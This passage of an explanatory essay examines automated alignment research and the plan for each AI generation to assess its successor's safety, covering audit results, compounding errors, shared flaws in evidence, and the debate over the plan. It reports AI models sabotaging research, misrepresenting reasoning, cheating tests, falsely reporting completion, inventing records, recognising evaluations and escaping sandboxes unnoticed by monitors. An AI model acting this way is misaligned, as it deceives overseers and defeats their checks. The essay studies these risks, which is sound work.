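Results on the held-out benchmarks answer part of this objection. Agents working on several benchmarks at once found improvements that carried over to questions the agents had never seen. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out tests that measure the same kind of failure as the benchmarks used in the search, so these tests can reveal a method that works only on familiar questions, but not a poor choice of what to measure. For example, a model that lies under pressure and a model that lies because someone tells it to may need different remedies, and the deception tests cover only the first. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out questions came from another part of a benchmark on which the agents were already trying to improve scores.

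The Petri audits go further because the auditor invents new situations, and their results are more mixed. On prompt injection, the winning method lowered the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1, most of the way to the ideal score of 1. On deception, the winning method closed 82 per cent of the benchmark headroom but lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to about 5.7, a little over a quarter of the way to 1. A method from the middle of the deception rankings did just as well in the audit, and one from the bottom, which had slightly improved the benchmark scores, made the audit score worse than with no training.

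Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so they can't say why the gains levelled off. The models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, or they may have been too small to improve much further. In another experiment, agents that had to propose unusual methods for reducing sycophancy got a higher benchmark score than the original agents, but their top-scoring method did worse in the audit. Benchmark and audit scores tend to rise together, but a developer can't assume that the method with the best benchmark score is the safest.

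The audits can also miss problems. Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, invented the scenarios and judged the replies, so they may all have overlooked the same things. The check for models that recognise a test relies on signs in the conversation, so a model that recognised the test without showing it would pass. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have written a test for them. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic also discusses how hard it is to build evaluations that predict real-world behaviour.

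People's choices mattered most in deciding how to treat refusals. Chen and colleagues ran the joint search on two larger open models, each for a week with twelve agents. On GLM-4-32B, the best accepted version scored 21.6. Another version scored 48.0 and was safer on nine of the ten failures, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests more often than the original model did. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 failed this check. Which of the two versions is safer depends on how much a needless refusal counts against a model. The agents could search for either kind of version, but people had to decide how many needless refusals to allow.

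### Which part of the research the agents automate

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates three kinds of work that developers might hand to AI. Empirical research designs and runs experiments towards a given aim. Conceptual research works out what the aim should be and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. Researchers usually design benchmarks alongside their experiments, but Cotton-Barratt counts benchmark design as conceptual work because it is much harder to automate. An agent can soon find out whether a new training method raised the benchmark score, but it has no comparable signal of progress when it proposes a new measure of deception.

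By this division, the small-model experiments automate empirical research, and Sonnet 5's training of Opus 4.8 is mostly direct work. People still did the conceptual work of choosing the ten failures, the benchmarks and the limit on refusals. Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be automated anyway, since it needs much the same skills as research on making AI more capable. That makes it more urgent to specify what the agents should measure.

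Cotton-Barratt also imagines a more ambitious kind of direct work, in which an AI that already cares about being aligned reflects on its own training and helps correct it. This resembles Christiano's hope that a roughly corrigible agent would become more corrigible, and Cotton-Barratt sees a similar difficulty in knowing whether the AI starts close enough to the right values. Sonnet 5 did the much narrower work of looking for training data that would raise another model's audit score, and it could succeed without caring whether that model was safe.

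## AI generations that assess the safety of their successors

Sonnet 5 trained one model that was slightly more capable than itself, and people decided what counted as an improvement. Some researchers and AI companies want to repeat this step many times and gradually let the AIs decide what counts as an improvement too. Each generation of AI would do much of the research on whether the next one is safe, a plan that people often call alignment bootstrapping.

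### The plan

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a typical plan for having each AI generation assess the safety of the next, then criticises it. We can call the generations Agent 0, Agent 1 and so on.

1. Developers build Agent 0, which can write code, run experiments and design tests. They confirm that it is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden goal.
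2. Agent 0 and human researchers study Agent 1. They produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates from all the evidence the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
3. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, and it helps to assess Agent 2.
4. The agents do more of the research in each generation, and take over the main responsibility once they outperform people at every relevant task.

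Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a plan of this kind in 2022. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the researcher Joshua Clymer each worked out versions in 2025, and the safety plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also rely on this approach. OpenAI already does part of this. Its *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that look for ways to make a model misbehave and adapt each attempt to the model's last response. The auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI plans to make such audits a core source of evidence for its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

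The best argument for the plan is that people and agents only ever have to check a system close to their own level, so no step has to be large. Developers can also study agents in ways they can't study human researchers, by running thousands of copies, repeating a task under different conditions and reading all the work. If an honest agent misjudges a weak successor, the damage is limited, and the developers can find out why, change the training and try again. After many such failures, they might know fairly well when to trust an agent's research.

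The plan doesn't need a full definition of safety, because the assessment covers only scheming. Whether an agent has a hidden goal is closer to a matter of fact than whether a chatbot may recommend tea for a cough, so people who disagree about medical advice can still look for the same thing. But researchers define scheming differently. Carlsmith has used the word only for models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. Bowkis and colleagues define it more broadly but still leave out isolated cheating, so an agent can pass the assessment and still do many things that people call unsafe.

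Even an agent without a hidden goal may be a poor judge of its successor. So before Agent 1 helps assess Agent 2, the developers have to estimate how well people will be able to check Agent 1's research.

### How agents could mislead their developers without meaning to

An early agent might already be scheming and sabotage the research. In tests by AISI, Claude Mythos Preview continued acts of sabotage about twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, and its outputs more often misrepresented its reasoning. The newer Opus 4.7 did not seem to behave this way, but the tests covered only a few scenarios. The research might also fail to produce a way to align the next agent, but then the developers would at least know that it had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that even if no agent is scheming, the research could convince developers that a dangerous successor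 is safe.

Their argument starts from the limits of measurement. Developers want to know whether an agent will deliberately do serious harm, but they can't safely test this by giving it the opportunity. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately flawed models, and detectors that read a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the agent's behaviour in the world.

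That judgement is a fuzzy task, meaning one with no clear criteria for a good result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as identifying pictures of buses, which nearly everyone can do without a definition of a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues think that every overall safety assessment involves at least two such tasks: deciding what to conclude from the proxies, and combining pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason.

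Even work that looks mechanical involves judgement. An agent searching for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviour to look for, what situation to create and how to interpret an ambiguous response. In the early generations, people would make the larger judgements, such as whether the experiments cover enough situations. Later, agents would invent new measures of alignment and write the assessments themselves, while people would read the results as a funding body reads reports from its projects. If an agent invented a flawed measure, the flaw would affect all the research that used it.

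Human scientists also make bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could keep running experiments, and believing in the aether did little harm in the meantime. In alignment research, however, developers who believe a mistaken assessment may release a dangerous agent before anyone discovers the error.

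Developers can survive mistakes about weak agents and learn from them. But the agents that could do irreversible harm will be the most capable ones, and lessons from weaker agents may not apply to them.

### Ten assessments in a row

Suppose each assessment is right with probability 0.95, given that all the earlier ones were right. The chance that ten in a row are right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

For a 95 per cent chance of getting all ten assessments right, each would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time. As in nested oversight, smaller gaps between generations make each step easier but increase the number of steps.

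The figure of 0.95 is invented, and the chance of error may change from one generation to the next. Agents may become better at assessment, but their successors may also become harder to assess. The table starts with a 5 per cent chance of error and shows how much the result depends on whether that chance rises or falls.

| Change in the chance of error | Chance that all ten assessments are right |
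|---|---|
| Halves with each generation | 90% |
| Stays at 5 per cent | 60% |
| Rises by one percentage point with each generation | 37% |

If developers wrongly conclude that an agent is scheming, they lose time and may discard a good system. Failing to detect a scheming agent is much worse because it also affects later assessments. If that agent then helps assess its successor, the 0.95 figure no longer applies, since the agent may deliberately get the assessment wrong.

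### Five studies with one flaw

Combining the evidence within a single assessment is difficult too. Suppose developers start with even odds that Agent 1 is scheming and then run five studies. An agent that isn't scheming passes every study, while a scheming agent has a one-in-two chance of passing each. If the studies are independent, each pass halves the odds of scheming, so five passes cut the odds by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, and the probability of scheming falls from 50 per cent to about 3 per cent.

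Now suppose the studies share a flaw, so that a scheming agent that passes one passes them all. The five passes together then cut the odds by a factor of only 2, the same as a single pass, and the probability of scheming is still 33 per cent.

Developers will usually not know which case they are in. Let c be the probability that the studies share such a flaw, and let n be the number of studies. A scheming agent then passes all of them with probability

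c/2 + (1 − c)/2ⁿ.

For five studies and c = 0.1, this is 0.078, so the odds fall by a factor of about 13. Adding more studies can't raise that factor above 20. A 10 per cent chance of a shared flaw therefore matters more than whether the developers run ten studies or a thousand.

Each study could be sound on its own and still share an assumption with the rest. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on one theory of how models come to behave as they do. A new ability can also undermine many results at once. If Agent 1 learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would lose its value.

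Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which claims depend on which. These would help with dependencies that somebody has noticed. Developers could instead ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, but they would then have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

### Why the mistakes may be harder to find

Human researchers also share assumptions and miss errors, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be worse in this respect, partly because of how developers train agents. Training on human feedback removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent's work contains 90 obvious mistakes and 10 that reviewers always miss. If training removes 80 of the obvious ones, the work is much better, but half of the remaining mistakes are ones that reviewers miss. The number of missed mistakes hasn't changed, but reviewers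 who find fewer errors may check less carefully.

Training may also increase the number of hidden mistakes. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) say in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name. Copies of one agent share training, so they are more likely to make the same errors than separate people are. Agents can also write far more papers than people have time to read. Eventually they may use concepts that no person can follow, so reviewers couldn't find the errors.

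Some of these reasons have more support than others. Studies of voting have found strongly correlated errors among language models, and agents can clearly produce more work than people can review. The concern that nobody will be able to follow the research is a prediction about much more capable systems, whereas today's models often fail in ways that are fairly easy to spot. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reports that it has finished in 29 per cent of cases. Bowkis and colleagues worry about what happens when such errors become harder to see, but they don't estimate how likely the plan is to fail.

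### How well models judge research

An agent that assesses its successor has to recognise good research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 per cent when Baig and colleagues used only scores given after discussion and with strong confidence. They then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77 per cent. People who talk to each other may come to share mistakes, so Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people who had held a separate discussion.

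The best model, Claude Fable 5, made the same choice as the researchers on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than chance. A model that guessed would do as well as Fable 5 about one time in 25, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

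Almost all the models in the study, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored too close to chance to rule out guessing. Those two were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents, so a model with strong general abilities may not be good at judging research proposals, even though Anthropic's automated researchers have beaten human ideas on benchmarks.

The low scores don't prove that the models chose badly, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Agreement among experts was treated as the right answer, so a model could score well by copying the experts' blind spots. The filtering also removed pairs on which the experts disagreed, but a real safety assessment has to include the hard questions. The people and the models both worked quickly. One commenter estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model wrote little and could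 not search the web.

A model may give scores similar to those of experts and still not share their preferences. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) found that AI judges' scores for research proposals could be close to a human panel's average even when the judges disagreed with the panel about which proposals were better.

### Tests that a model recognises

Even an excellent judge needs tests that reveal how a model normally behaves. AISI examined new models before their release and published its findings in December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In 96 per cent of runs of one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

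A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a stricter measure that Anthropic used. An investigator examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during safety audits, and a judge model decided whether Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The judge found evidence of this in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic reports almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

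Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

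The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it respected the warning 61 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it respected the warning 23 per cent of the time, perhaps because it took the warning for a trick. The test cases matched the real ones only roughly, and six models are too few for a general conclusion.

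OpenAI adds that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore help rank the models even though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour for each. A ranking is enough for a developer who only has to choose the safer of two models, but bootstrapping requires an estimate of the probability that the next agent is scheming.

Several tests can also fail together if a model recognises them as tests. If a scheming agent behaves well in all five studies in the earlier example because it recognises them, passing all five is no better evidence than passing one. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise, and that evidence good enough for one generation may not be enough for its successor. Agent N therefore can't rely on repeating the tests it passed to assess Agent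 N+1.

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model could evade detection and using the result to decide how far to trust its good behaviour. Some of AISI's other tests measure this kind of ability by having models try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can do, while a monitor watches their actions but not their written reasoning. Mythos 5.2 escaped the least secure sandbox unnoticed in 45 per cent of its real attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. This was an early version with its safeguards switched off, and it refused in 64 per cent of the runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

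AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. The monitor's reports are part of the evidence in a safety assessment, so a model that goes undetected also makes the assessment more favorable than it should be.

### Two ways to train a better assessor

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do hard-to-supervise tasks well at the first attempt, since developers may not get a second. Agents can't learn to do this directly from human approval, because approval doesn't show that work on these tasks is correct. The paper considers two alternatives.

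Developers could train agents on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, the tendency of a skill learned on one task to carry over to another. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Developers can check these predictions, and the agent might also become good at designing new experiments that reveal dishonesty. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't check whether the skill has carried over, because they would have to grade the harder task.

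Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' success at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is little evidence that their skills will generalise to tasks that people judge badly, because people can judge writing well enough to train models on it directly. They think a detailed theory of how models generalise might let developers predict when a skill will carry over, but researchers don't have one yet.

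The other approach is to improve the supervision. Developers could train the human judges better or use the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing a summary of other people's anonymous answers. These measures can't overcome the limits of human judgement, so developers would probably also need methods like debate, which still has no good way to combine evidence that shares a flaw.

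One proposal for reducing this problem is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and the first agent would score higher the more accurate the predictions were. People would then have fewer papers to check and fewer connections between them to work out. But because the score rewards faithfulness to the original research, high-scoring studies would repeat any mistakes in it.

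The two approaches could support each other, since better supervision would let developers check whether a skill had carried over. If neither works, developers may have to rely on an agent's own assessment of its judgement. This would not tell them whether the judgement is good, because the assessment depends on the same judgement they are trying to check.

Researchers can test both approaches on questions that someone can already answer. They could give an agent the notes from a finished research project that was not in its training data and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could ask novices to judge specialist work with an agent's help and compare their verdicts with an expert's. They could also have one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them. Good results would still leave some doubt, because people can answer all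 of these test questions but may not be able to tell whether a more capable agent is scheming.

### The dispute over whether to try

Some critics think companies shouldn't rely on the plan even if researchers make progress on these problems. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argues that companies planning to have AI solve alignment are admitting that they don't expect to solve it themselves. The problem is of unknown difficulty, the method is untried, and failure could kill everyone. Dickens thinks these facts are enough to reject the plan, even without a detailed account of how it would fail. He compares it to planning a moon landing with wooden rockets before anyone has invented metalworking, and counting a switch from maple to oak as progress.

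Dickens also doubts that companies would carry out the plan properly. They now assign most of their human researchers to making AI more capable, and he expects them to use their AI researchers in the same way. He thinks that even if companies did what they typically describe, there would be a more than 50% chance that everyone dies. He would prefer the whole world to stop developing superintelligent AI until people can prove that it is safe, and he wants companies to say publicly that their plans are dangerously risky.

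Supporters reply that if AI speeds up capabilities research while people do all the safety research by hand, safety will fall further behind with each generation. Baig and colleagues give this as a reason why automating safety research might become necessary. One reply to Dickens adds that a company might not need to spend a larger share of its resources on alignment. If it spends 5 per cent now and keeps doing so, that share will produce much more research as the agents improve. This might be enough, but only if the difficulty of alignment does not grow even faster.

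Supporters assume that companies will keep building more capable systems quickly. If they do, automated safety research may well be better than leaving the work to people who can't keep up. But this doesn't make the plan safe, and it isn't a reason to prefer it to a slowdown that governments and companies could agree on. Dickens recognises that someone could accept the plan as the least bad option because a rival might otherwise build superintelligence with even worse methods. He disagrees, but respects that position more than company roadmaps that omit the danger.

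Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, also thinks AI developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and risk management to stop later, when it matters most. In his 2026 lectures, published with Wiblin, he estimates a roughly 50% chance of an AI takeover if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. More time between generations would give people a better chance of finding a flaw shared by all the evidence before the next agent starts work, though it would not by itself remove the flaw.
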